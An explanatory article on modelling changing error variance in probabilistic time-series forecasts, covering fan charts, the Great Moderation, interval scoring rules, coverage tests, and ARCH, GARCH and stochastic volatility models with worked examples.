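# Changing error variance in probabilistic time-series forecasting: stochastic volatility and when it improves forecast intervals

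## What is changing error variance, and why do forecast intervals depend on it?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible future values instead of giving a single number. Demographers make probabilistic forecasts of population, and the Bank of England, Norges Bank and Sveriges Riksbank routinely publish probabilistic forecasts as fan charts (Clark, 2009, *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*). A fan chart shows a central path surrounded by bands that widen over time. The width of the bands depends on how large the forecaster expects the errors to be, and many standard models use one estimate of that size for every period. But economic and population series have calm and volatile periods, and forecast errors tend to be larger in the volatile ones. Statisticians call this changing error variance, or heteroscedasticity. Stochastic volatility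 is a widely used way to model it, in which the size of the errors follows its own random process.

### Centre and scale

A forecaster can split the next value of a series into two parts:

y_t = m_t + σ_t e_t

Here y_t is the value in period t. The centre, m_t, is the model's prediction from earlier data, and e_t is a random shock with mean zero and variance one. Multiplying the shock by the scale, σ_t, gives the forecast error, σ_t e_t, which is the part of y_t that the model cannot predict. The variance of this error, σ_t², is the error variance. If m_t is 2% growth and σ_t is 3 percentage points, an error of three points is ordinary and an error of nine is very rare, at least when the shocks follow a normal distribution.

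A point forecast consists of m_t alone. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every range of values of y_t, so it also needs σ_t and the shape of the distribution of e_t. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. With normal shocks, the 90% interval runs from m_t − 1.645σ_t to m_t + 1.645σ_t. Doubling σ_t doubles the interval's width but doesn't change the point forecast.

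In a constant-variance (homoscedastic) model, σ_t has the same value in every period, whereas in a changing-variance (heteroscedastic) model it differs between periods, series or groups.

A series can become more volatile even if its error variance stays the same. A simple autoregression predicts a series from its own past: y_t = φy_{t−1} + σe_t, where φ is between −1 and 1 and e_t has variance 1. The error variance is σ², and the variance of y_t is σ²/(1 − φ²). The series can therefore become more volatile because the shocks grow (a larger σ) or because their effects last longer (a φ closer to one), but only a change in σ changes the error variance.

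The error variance also depends on the model, since better predictors leave less unexplained. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) shows that the parameters of a linear model, including its error variance, can appear to drift when the underlying economy is stable but non-linear. A forecaster can use a changing variance without knowing why it changes. The cause matters more to someone using the changes as evidence about policy.

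### Long-run variance and variance today

The long-run (or unconditional) variance of the errors is their variance over the whole life of the process. The conditional variance is their variance given what the forecaster knows today. If the expected error is zero whatever happened in the past, the long-run variance is the average of the conditional variances. The conditional variance can therefore rise and fall while the long-run variance stays fixed, so a forecast interval for next quarter should be based on the conditional variance.

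Engle (1982) introduced this distinction to econometrics in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*. Engle called a constant one-period forecast variance an "implausible assumption" and proposed a model, ARCH, in which recent errors help predict the size of the next one. When Engle applied the model to British inflation, the estimated variances rose substantially in the 1970s. In the same year as Engle's paper, Stephen Taylor published an early stochastic volatility model for financial prices. In Taylor's model the variance has random shocks of its own, whereas in ARCH past data determine it. According to Shephard and Andersen (2008), in *Stochastic Volatility*, Barr Rosenberg had anticipated much of Taylor's model in an unpublished 1972 paper.

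How long today's error variance stays informative depends on how the variance moves over time. If it tends to return to a long-run level, today's value is quite informative about the next few periods and less so about distant ones. Some models have no such level, including Clark's density-forecasting model, where the logarithm of each error variance follows a random walk, so a rise has no built-in tendency to reverse.

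### Two series whose variance changed

The standard economic example is the Great Moderation, the fall in the volatility of the US economy in the mid-1980s. According to the St. Louis Fed's *International Economic Trends* (2005), the standard deviation of quarterly growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) was 4.7 percentage points before 1984 and 2.1 afterwards. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, tested 168 quarterly series for breaks in their conditional variance and found significant breaks between 1983 and 1985 in about 40% of them. For measures of real activity, they traced the decline to smaller error variance (a lower σ in the notation above) rather than to changes in the autoregressive coefficients (φ).

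The recession of 2007–2009 undid much of the earlier fall in volatility. Clark (2009), in *Is the Great Moderation Over?*, fitted a model whose coefficients and error variance could both change over time. The estimated standard deviation of annualised GDP growth fell from 5.4% in 1980 to 2.1% in 1986, but by the second quarter of 2009 it was back at 3.5%, about its 1983 level. Changes in the error variance again drove these swings. The rise was less widespread than the earlier fall. Volatility increased sharply for goods, investment and overall inflation, but less for services and for inflation without food and energy.

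Economists disagree about what caused the Great Moderation. Stock and Watson attributed 10–25% of it to improved policy and most of the rest to smaller shocks of various kinds. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* questions whether shocks were smaller in a period that included the 1987 stock market crash, the Asian financial crisis and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. These views conflict less than they seem to, because error variance measures how far output strayed from its forecast, and a financial crisis that barely moved GDP adds little to it.

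It was also unclear in 2009 whether the higher volatility would last. Clark expected volatility to shift occasionally between high and low levels but usually be low. A later VoxEU article, using data going back to the nineteenth century, concluded that the Great Moderation had survived the recession.

Population growth gives an even starker example. In *Integrating uncertainty in time series population forecasts*, Abel, Bijak and colleagues (2013) modelled the year-to-year change in the population growth rate of England and Wales from 1841 to 2007. They judged that the mean of this change looked stable but that a constant variance was "not justifiable". In their stochastic volatility model, the standard deviation of the errors was highest during the world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, and lowest in 2001. These estimates are uncertain, but even the 10th percentile of the estimated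 standard deviation in the war and pandemic years was above the 90th percentile for 2007.

*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) estimates the volatility of shocks to US output from 1875 onwards. The largest peaks came at the end of the First World War, in the Great Depression, in the Second World War and during the COVID-19 crisis.

### What a single variance does to the interval

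If a forecaster fits a constant-variance model to a sample in which half the quarters are turbulent and half are calm, the fitted variance will be close to the average of the turbulent and calm variances. We can make a rough calculation from the St. Louis Fed's figures for GDP growth, assuming that growth is normally distributed around the same known mean in both periods and that nothing else helps to predict it. The average variance is (4.7² + 2.1²)/2 = 13.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.64 points and a 90% interval of about 6.0 points either side of the mean.

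| Period | Standard deviation | Correct 90% interval | Constant-variance interval | Outcomes inside the constant-variance interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent (before 1984) | 4.7 | ±7.7 | ±6.0 | about 80% |
| Calm (after 1984) | 2.1 | ±3.5 | ±6.0 | over 99% |

In the calm period the interval is over 70% wider than it needs to be. In the turbulent period one outcome in five falls outside it, twice the stated rate. Over both periods together almost exactly 90% of outcomes fall inside, so neither problem is visible in the average coverage.

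Clark described the same problem in forecasts of GDP growth. A constant-variance model fitted to 1960–2006 would probably have produced intervals for 2007 that were far too wide, because the sample included the turbulent 1970s. Dropping the old data would have worked in 2007, but a forecaster who fitted the model to 1985–2008 in late 2008 would probably have produced intervals for 2009 that were too narrow. A shorter sample helps only while the variance stays where it was during that sample. Forecasters could restart the sample after each change in variance if changes were rare and easy to recognise. The Great Moderation suggests they can't count on this, because many economists had come to regard it as permanent.

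Replacing the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one does not solve the problem either, because if its scale is fixed, the forecast intervals are as wide in a calm quarter as in a turbulent one. Such a distribution may still describe the errors well over the whole sample, since a mixture of normal distributions with different variances has fat tails, as Shephard and Andersen explain for asset returns.

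### Bayesian prediction and the sources of uncertainty

So far the calculation has treated m_t and σ_t as known. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them, and the estimates are uncertain. Much of the work on stochastic volatility deals with this through Bayesian statistics, which describes every unknown quantity by a probability distribution. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows:

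1. The forecaster writes down a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible for the model's parameters before seeing the data.
2. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each set of parameter values. The result is the posterior distribution, which gives most weight to values that fit both the data and the prior.
3. A computer draws one set of parameter values from the posterior and simulates a future value of the series from the model with those parameters.
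4. It repeats the third step thousands of times. The simulated values together approximate the predictive distribution.

The mean of the simulated values can serve as the point forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and T for the last observed period, the predictive distribution is

p(y_{T+1} | data) = ∫ p(y_{T+1} | θ, data) p(θ | data) dθ

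which is the forecast for known parameters, averaged over the posterior. With stochastic volatility the simulation has an extra layer. For each of 10,000 retained draws, Clark first simulated a path for the error variances over the next eight quarters, and then drew the shocks to the economy with those variances. The resulting intervals reflect uncertainty about future volatility as well as its current level.

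Four sources of uncertainty bear on a forecast of this kind:

- **Future shocks.** Even a forecaster who knew the true model could not predict e_t.
- **Parameters.** A finite sample leaves the coefficients and the variances uncertain.
- **Model choice.** The model itself may be wrong. Abel and colleagues gave 27 models equal prior probability and averaged their forecasts, weighting each model by its posterior probability.
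- **Measurement.** For the population of England and Wales, they judged measurement error practically insignificant. For GDP it is a real difficulty, since statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and Clark had to choose which estimate to count as the outcome (the second one available).

Changing error variance concerns the first of these, the size of future shocks. For a single model, the variance of the predictive distribution is the average of σ² across the posterior draws plus the variance of the centre m across those draws. In a stable model, more data shrinks the uncertainty about the centre towards zero but does not remove the shocks, which usually account for most of the interval's width at short horizons. An error in σ_t therefore affects the interval almost directly.

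### Vector autoregressions and ablations

Much of the evidence on these models comes from vector autoregressions (VARs). A VAR predicts each of several series, such as growth, inflation and an interest rate, from past values of all of them. The covariance matrix of its errors, Σ, is constant in the basic version and becomes Σ_t when the error variances change over time. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) adds prior distributions on the coefficients, which keeps a model with many coefficients from fitting noise. Ferreira and colleagues describe BVARs with stochastic volatility as a workhorse of forecasting, and Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, use a stochastic volatility VAR as the benchmark for their own model.

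An ablation compares a full model with the same model after one component is removed. Clark's study includes one, comparing a BVAR with stochastic volatility to a BVAR with the same variables and the same kind of priors but a constant Σ. The two models differ in how they set the scale of the errors, so comparing only their point forecasts would leave out that scale, which the removed component was meant to estimate.

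## How is a forecast interval judged, and why can average coverage mislead?

Comparing models that treat the error variance differently requires a measure that responds to the width of their intervals. The usual measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Of 200 90% intervals, about 180 should contain the outcome. But a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by issuing infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one otherwise. Those intervals would be useless, so correct coverage is necessary but far from sufficient for a good forecast.

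### Coverage, conditional coverage and sharpness

Let l_t and u_t be the ends of the interval for period t, and 1 − α its stated probability, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% interval. Coverage is correct if, on average over all periods,

P(l_t ≤ y_t ≤ u_t) = 1 − α

Conditional coverage is correct if the same equation holds in every period, given what the forecaster knew beforehand:

P(l_t ≤ y_t ≤ u_t | information up to t − 1) = 1 − α

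Conditional coverage is a much stricter standard than average coverage. If forecasters can tell in advance that a quarter will be turbulent, their 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes in turbulent quarters and also 90% in calm ones. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature assumed a constant error variance "even when this is clearly violated" and tested only average coverage.

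Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts, and it depends on the forecasts alone, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, where calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They illustrated the principle with a simulation of 10,000 periods. In each period they drew a mean μ_t from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters predicted the outcome:

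| Forecaster | Forecast distribution | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ_t, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2, whatever μ_t is | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Half the ideal forecast, half a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | At random: the ideal forecast shifted up by 0.5, shifted down by 0.5, or with variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 |

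The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals. Width is not always a safe tie-breaker, though. Gneiting and colleagues also constructed a forecaster who is calibrated only on average and issues sharper forecasts than the true distributions justify.

### Probability integral transforms

An interval uses only two points of the predictive distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it:

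p_t = F_t(y_t)

where F_t(y) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than y. An outcome at the 95th percentile of its forecast has a PIT of 0.95. If the forecasts are right, the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for one-step forecasts they are also independent of each other.

Forecasters usually plot the PITs as a histogram, which should be flat. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide on average, a U shape suggests they are too narrow, and a slope suggests a biased centre. The histogram also shows the coverage of every central interval. For example, the share of PITs between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the 90% interval.

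A PIT histogram is still an average over periods. All four forecasters in the simulation produced essentially flat histograms. Every forecast by Hamill's forecaster is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of its PITs differs from the uniform distribution by at most 0.0032.

### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast and its outcome, and the forecaster with the better average score ranks higher. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Three proper rules are common in this field.

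The **interval score** adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the interval. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so missing by 0.1 adds as much to the score as two extra units of width. The best scores go to narrow intervals that miss rarely and by little. The score is proper for central intervals, which leave a probability of α/2 on each side.

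The **log score** is the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome, log f_t(y_t), and higher is better. It does not depend on the density at any other value. A single outcome with a very low predictive density can dominate the average score.

The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

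Here 1{z ≥ y} is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form suits Bayesian models, whose forecasts are collections of simulated values. CRPS is in the units of the data, and lower values are better. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error. Unlike the log score, it rewards probability placed near the outcome, and is less sensitive to extreme misses.

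An improper scoring rule can lead to a badly wrong choice of variance. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure whose spread was too small and looked for the best factor to multiply it by. The log score was best at a factor of 2.41 and CRPS at 1.62. An improper rule that used the density itself, without the logarithm, was best at 0.05, which would have cut the spread by 95%. Proper rules can also disagree when no candidate forecast is exactly right, as the log score and CRPS did here. The log score favoured a wider distribution because it penalises outcomes far from the forecast more heavily.

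### A worked example with two levels of variance

Suppose forecast errors are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in half the periods (calm) and 3 in the other half (turbulent). One forecaster uses a single variance throughout, while another knows whether each coming period will be calm or turbulent.

The average variance is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, so the constant-variance model has a standard deviation of √5 = 2.236. Its 90% interval is ±1.645 × 2.236 = ±3.68, with a width of 7.36. The correct intervals are ±1.645 in calm periods and ±4.93 in turbulent ones. Their widths are 3.29 and 9.87, which average 6.58.

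In a calm period, when the standard deviation is 1, the interval ±3.68 contains 99.98% of outcomes. In a turbulent period, when the standard deviation is 3, the same interval extends only 1.226 standard deviations either side of the centre and contains 78.0% of outcomes. The average of the two coverage rates is 89.0%.

**Interval score.** For an interval ±c and errors with standard deviation σ, let k = c/σ. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, the expected score of a 90% interval is

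2c + 40σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))]

For the correct intervals, k is 1.645, so the bracket is 0.1031 − 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.0209. The expected score is 3.29 + 0.84 = 4.13 in calm periods and three times that, 12.38, in turbulent ones, for a mean of 8.25. The constant interval scores 7.36 in calm periods, where it almost never misses. In turbulent periods, the bracket is 0.1882 − 1.226 × 0.1101 = 0.0532 and the penalty is 120 × 0.0532 = 6.38, which raises the score to 13.74 and gives a mean of 10.55.

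If a normal forecast has standard deviation s and the true standard deviation is σ, the expected log score is −½log(2πs²) − σ²/(2s²). Using the correct variance instead of a constant one raises the score per observation by 0.40 in calm periods (from −1.82 to −1.42) and by 0.11 in turbulent ones (from −2.62 to −2.52), for an average gain of 0.26.

The expected CRPS is √(2/π) × [√(s² + σ²) − s/√2]. The constant variance scores 0.69 in calm periods and 1.72 in turbulent ones, while the correct variance scores 0.56 and 1.69.

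**Point accuracy.** Both forecasters predict 0 every time. Their mean squared error is 5 and their root mean squared error (RMSE) is 2.24.

| Measure | Constant variance | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, calm periods | 99.98% | 90% |
| Coverage, turbulent periods | 78% | 90% |
| Average coverage | 89% | 90% |
| Average width | 7.36 | 6.58 |
| Mean interval score (lower is better) | 10.55 | 8.25 |
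| Mean log score (higher is better) | −2.22 | −1.97 |
| Mean CRPS (lower is better) | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| RMSE | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The constant-variance forecast's average coverage is off by only one percentage point, but its interval score is 28% worse than the correct forecast's. Its CRPS is only 7% worse, so how large the benefit of modeling changing variance appears depends heavily on the choice of score.

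The average coverage is nearly correct partly because the level happens to be 90%. At the 50% level, the constant-variance interval is ±1.51, which contains 87% of calm outcomes and 38% of turbulent ones, or 63% on average. Checking several levels would have exposed the problem. Gneiting and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. An autoregression covered 90.4% of outcomes at the 90% level but 55.6% at the 50% level, and its PITs were correlated over several hours in a way that suggested the error variance was changing. Another method, which allowed for changing variance and different weather regimes, covered only 88.4% at the 90% level, but its intervals were 19% narrower and its CRPS was 0.97, compared with 1.12 for the autoregression. Its point forecasts were also better, so the improvement can't all be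 attributed to the variance model.

A fifty-fifty mixture of the two normal distributions is fat-tailed and fits these errors exactly. Its fixed 90% interval is ±3.85, which has an average coverage of exactly 90% but an interval score of 10.53, barely better than 10.55. Nearly all of the improvement from 10.55 to 8.25 therefore comes from knowing which kind of period is coming. A real forecaster has to estimate the current variance, so 8.25 is a best case. If nothing known in advance distinguished the two kinds of period, the mixture would be the ideal forecast.

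### Christoffersen's tests

A correct 90% interval misses 10% of the time, and a miss today says nothing about a miss tomorrow. Christoffersen's tests examine these two properties separately and then together. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, gives the formulas. With T₁ misses in T periods, T₀ = T − T₁ and an observed miss rate of π = T₁/T, the coverage statistic is

LR = −2 log[α^T₁ (1 − α)^T₀ / (π^T₁ (1 − π)^T₀)]

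If the true coverage equals the nominal level, the likelihood ratio statistic for coverage follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so a value above 3.84 rejects correct coverage at the 5% level. The independence test uses another likelihood ratio, also with a threshold of 3.84, to compare the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a success. The sum of the two statistics tests conditional coverage, with a threshold of 5.99.

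The worked example shows how weak these tests can be. Over 100 calm periods followed by 100 turbulent ones, with counts set close to their expected values, the constant-variance interval has 22 misses, all in the turbulent half. The coverage statistic is 0.22, far too small to reject. A miss follows 5 of the 22 misses (23%) and 17 of the 178 successes (10%), which gives an independence statistic of 2.85 and a joint statistic of 3.07. The interval therefore passes all three tests, even with 200 periods, the equivalent of fifty years of quarterly data.

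This agrees with *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* by Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), which found that tests of this kind have relatively low power in realistic small samples. One reason is that the independence test compares only consecutive periods, while volatility can stay high for years with misses scattered through them. Pajhede extends the test to check whether a miss is more likely after any miss in the last k periods. Small samples also make the chi-squared thresholds unreliable, so Pajhede recommends simulating the correct ones. Wallis (2001) derived exact small-sample distributions for tests of this type and applied them to the Bank of England's fan charts and a survey of US forecasters.

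A more direct check is to compute coverage separately for calm and turbulent periods, classified using only information available beforehand, such as the size of recent errors. In the example, the coverage statistic is 12.4 for the turbulent half and 21.1 for the calm half, so the hypothesis of correct coverage is easily rejected in both. The classification must not use the outcomes being forecast, because even a perfect interval looks bad in periods chosen for their large errors.

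### Good averages from bad intervals

An interval with a biased centre can still have the right average coverage if it is wide enough. If the errors are standard normal but the forecaster puts the centre 1 too high, an interval from −1.28 to 3.28 still contains 90% of outcomes. Almost all the misses fall below the interval, which is 39% wider than a correctly centred one and scores 5.51 instead of 4.13. Something similar happened to one set of intervals in Clark's study of US forecasts. Counting misses above and below the interval separately reveals the bias, as does a sloping PIT histogram.

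Pooling coverage across series creates the same problem. If the calm and turbulent periods in the worked example were instead a stable series and a volatile one, both given the same interval, the arithmetic would be the same, and the 89% average would not match the coverage of either series.

Calibration errors at different forecast horizons can also offset each other. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained forecasting models on 55 dataset configurations. The average calibration error was 40% higher when calibration was measured separately at each horizon than when all horizons were pooled. Even at a single horizon, average coverage can hide errors of opposite sign. When one model predicted high pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, but errors at other predicted pollution levels largely offset this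 in the average.

Multi-step forecasts also complicate the tests because they overlap. If forecasts of growth over the next four quarters are issued every quarter, each shares three of its four quarters with the next forecast. One large shock can therefore cause several misses in a row, even if every interval is correct. For ideal forecasts h steps ahead, misses and PITs can be dependent up to h − 1 periods apart. An independence test that ignores this dependence would reject good forecasts, and treating forty overlapping forecasts as forty independent observations would overstate the evidence. A simple remedy is to test only every h-th forecast, but this leaves a much smaller sample.

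### Is a shorter interval with the same coverage better?

Many studies report both coverage and average width, and prefer the narrower interval when coverage is equal. When variance changes, this can favour intervals that cover too much in calm periods and too little in turbulent ones. Such intervals achieve 90% average coverage with the smallest average width, because covering another 1% of outcomes takes more extra width in a turbulent period than in a calm one. In the worked example, intervals of ±2.04 and ±4.22 have exactly 90% average coverage and an average width of 6.27, narrower than the correct 6.58. But they cover only 84% of turbulent outcomes, and their interval score is 8.58, worse than the correct intervals' 8.25.

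Gneiting and Raftery gave a more extreme example, using 100,000 forecasts from the process X_{t+1} = ½X_t + (1 + ½X_t)ε_t, where ε_t is standard normal and the size of the error depends on the current value. They compared three 95% intervals, each of which covered between 94.9% and 95.1% of outcomes. The first was based on the true conditional distribution and had an average width of 4.00. The second was fixed, with a width of 5.45. The third was designed to minimise average width and had an average width of 3.79, because it shrank to a single point when the variance was highest. Its interval score was about 11% worse than the first interval's.

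A forecaster can exploit the same weakness by randomizing intervals. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times when 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient zero to four years. Bob picks three-quarters of his patients at random and tells them zero to five years, and he tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's have an average length of 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

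Min and colleagues applied Bob's trick to conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data. They replaced a random share of intervals with single points and widened the others to compensate. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and the average length fell on nine of ten datasets. They had deliberately biased the data to imitate a misspecified model, and they prove that the trick fails in some other settings. The result therefore shows that coverage and average length can mislead even when used together, but not how often published studies go wrong. Splitting the patients into groups would not expose the trick either, because Bob picks patients at random.

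The proposed remedy, interval stability, measures how much an interval's length varies when the forecaster reruns the method on the same input. It detects the problem with Bob's method, but it is zero for any deterministic method, including one that produces a constant-variance interval that is wrong in every period. The interval score penalises both Bob's intervals and the wrong constant-variance interval. For standard normal errors, a single point at the centre has an expected score of 15.96, against 4.13 for the correct 90% interval.

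Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue that even the interval score is not a general solution, because it is proper only if everyone knows which quantiles the forecaster meant. A 90% interval might leave 5% of the probability on each side, or 2% on one side and 8% on the other. They found that a variety of popular approaches fail without that knowledge, and recommended comparing whole predictive distributions with a proper rule such as the log score. The objection matters mainly for published intervals whose construction is unclear, since a study that computes central intervals from its own models knows the quantiles. Even then, a stochastic volatility model produces a full predictive distribution, so the study can report the log score or CRPS with little extra work.

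## Which models let the error variance change over time?

Forecasters rarely know whether the next period will be calm or turbulent, so they have to estimate its variance from past data. The models they use differ in what makes the variance change, which affects how much the forecast interval widens after a large error and how long it stays wide.

Write ε_t = σ_t e_t for the forecast error in period t, where e_t is standard normal unless stated otherwise. The expected variance k periods after the last observation, T, is E[σ²_{T+k}]. If the series carries past shocks forward, the interval k steps ahead must also cover the shocks in between. For the autoregression y_t = φy_{t−1} + ε_t, the variance of the k-step forecast error is

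E[σ²_{T+k}] + φ² E[σ²_{T+k−1}] + … + φ^{2(k−1)} E[σ²_{T+1}]

When φ = 1, as for a level that accumulates its changes, this is the plain sum of the expected variances.

### ARCH and GARCH

In the simplest version of Engle's ARCH model, the last squared error sets the next variance:

σ²_{t+1} = ω + αε_t²

Neil Shephard's *Statistical aspects of ARCH and stochastic volatility* gives the expected variance k steps ahead as ω(1 + α + … + α^{k−1}) + α^k ε_T². The coefficient α sets both how strongly the variance reacts to an error and how slowly that reaction fades. For 95% of the excess variance to persist each period, α must be 0.95. If ω = 0.05, the long-run variance is then 1, and a single error of 3 raises the next variance to 8.6.

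Engle softened this by including several past errors with declining weights. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, instead added the last variance to the equation:

σ²_{t+1} = ω + αε_t² + βσ_t²

This is the GARCH(1,1) model. In *The story of GARCH* (2023), Bollerslev recalls programming it as a graduate student, the day after the econometrician David Hendry asked whether ARCH could be made more general. The first published application was to US inflation from 1948 to 1983. In GARCH, α sets the reaction to an error and α + β sets the persistence. If α + β is below 1, the long-run variance is σ̄² = ω/(1 − α − β). Since the expected value of a future squared error is its variance, the gap from the long-run level shrinks by the same proportion at every step:

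E[σ²_{T+k}] = σ̄² + (α + β)^{k−1}(σ²_{T+1} − σ̄²)

With ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the long-run variance is 1. If the current variance is 1 and the error is 3, the next variance is 0.05 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.8. The half-width of the 90% interval rises from 1.64 to 2.21. The excess over the long-run variance, 0.8, then shrinks by 5% a step, so it halves in 13 to 14 steps.

| Periods after the error | Expected variance | Approximate 90% half-width |
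|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.11 |
| 14 | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| 41 | 1.10 | 1.73 |

These half-widths are approximate after the first period because later variances depend on errors that have not happened yet. Intervals also widen faster than they narrow. Even an error of zero lowers the next variance only from 1 to 0.90, and the half-width to 1.56.

If α + β equals 1 and ω is positive, the variance has no long-run level, and its expected value rises by ω every period without limit. In a short sample, the estimate of α + β can easily reach 1 even when the true value is lower. Shephard reports simulations in which the true value was 0.9. The estimate was 1 or more in 21% of samples with 100 observations and in 2% of samples with 1,000. Twenty-five years of quarterly data provide only 100 observations, so long-range forecast intervals from a GARCH model of an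 economic series can depend on a poor estimate of α + β.

Bollerslev's later article describes GARCH(1,1) as surprisingly hard to beat out of sample. Part of the evidence is a study by Hansen and Lunde. According to *Density Forecasts and the Leverage Effect* (2016), they compared over three hundred GARCH-type models and found none better than GARCH(1,1) for exchange rates. Because the study covered only GARCH-type models, it provides little evidence about how GARCH compares with stochastic volatility.

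### Stochastic volatility with a long-run level

Stochastic volatility (SV) models work with the log-volatility h_t, the logarithm of the error variance, which guarantees that the variance σ_t² = exp(h_t) is positive. In the version that Abel and colleagues used for population growth, log-volatility follows an autoregression:

h_{t+1} = μ + ψ(h_t − μ) + τη_{t+1}

Here μ is the long-run mean of log-volatility, ψ is its persistence (between −1 and 1) and η is a standard normal shock, independent of e. The volatility of volatility, τ, sets how far the variance can move in one period.

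To find the expected future variance, suppose the forecaster knows h_T. Repeated substitution shows that h_{T+k} is normal, with mean μ + ψ^k(h_T − μ) and variance

V_k = τ²(1 − ψ^{2k})/(1 − ψ²)

The exponential of a normal variable with mean m and variance V has expected value exp(m + V/2), so

E[σ²_{T+k}] = exp[μ + ψ^k(h_T − μ) + V_k/2]

As the horizon lengthens, today's departure from the long-run mean fades, as in GARCH, and the uncertainty about log-volatility, V_k, grows. This growing uncertainty raises the expected variance even when log-volatility starts at μ, because equal moves up and down in the logarithm change the variance by unequal amounts. For example, doubling a variance of 1 adds 1, but halving it subtracts only 0.5. The expected variance settles at exp(μ + V/2), where V = τ²/(1 − ψ²) is the long-run variance of log-volatility.

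### Stochastic volatility without one

Setting ψ = 1 turns log-volatility into a random walk, as in Clark's forecasting model:

h_{t+1} = h_t + τη_{t+1}

The uncertainty about log-volatility is now V_k = kτ², which grows without limit, and

E[σ²_{T+k}] = σ_T² exp(kτ²/2)

The expected variance therefore grows exponentially. The comparison below uses τ = 0.2 and a current variance of 1 for both versions, with ψ = 0.95 and μ = 0 for the stationary one.

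| Periods ahead | Expected variance, stationary | Expected variance, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 7.39 |

The choice matters a great deal for a population forecast that runs for decades, but hardly at all for a two-year forecast with quarterly data.

However, the expected variance overstates how much the interval widens. In the random-walk model, the median future variance is 1 at every horizon, and the average rises because a few simulated paths reach very large values. Forty periods ahead, the 90% interval has a half-width of about 2.23, compared with 2.45 for a normal distribution with the same variance.

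Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (2003), in *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models with Fat-tails and Correlated Errors*, ruled out the random walk in advance because it would mean that portfolio managers should permanently rebalance after every volatility shock, which they considered unrealistic for financial markets. The argument is weaker for an economy or a population, where institutions, medicine and the statistics themselves can change permanently. For example, the fall in US volatility in the 1980s looked permanent for more than twenty years.

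*Modeling Randomly Walking Volatility with Chained Gamma Distributions* (2022) starts from a random walk with normal shocks, written for the inverse of the variance, and looks for shocks to log-volatility with fatter tails. Such shocks leave volatility nearly unchanged most of the time but occasionally move it a long way.

### Why unknown volatility gives fat tails

In a GARCH model, past data and the parameters determine the next variance exactly. *GARCH options via local risk minimization* (2009) identifies this predictability as the main difference from stochastic volatility (SV). In an SV model, the variance has its own shocks. Even with known parameters and an endless record of past errors, the next variance would be uncertain, because the shock η_{T+1} has not happened yet and h_T is observed only indirectly through the data.

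Because volatility is unobserved, the predictive distribution has to average over it as well as over the parameters, as Martin and colleagues require for any unobserved quantity in a Bayesian forecast.

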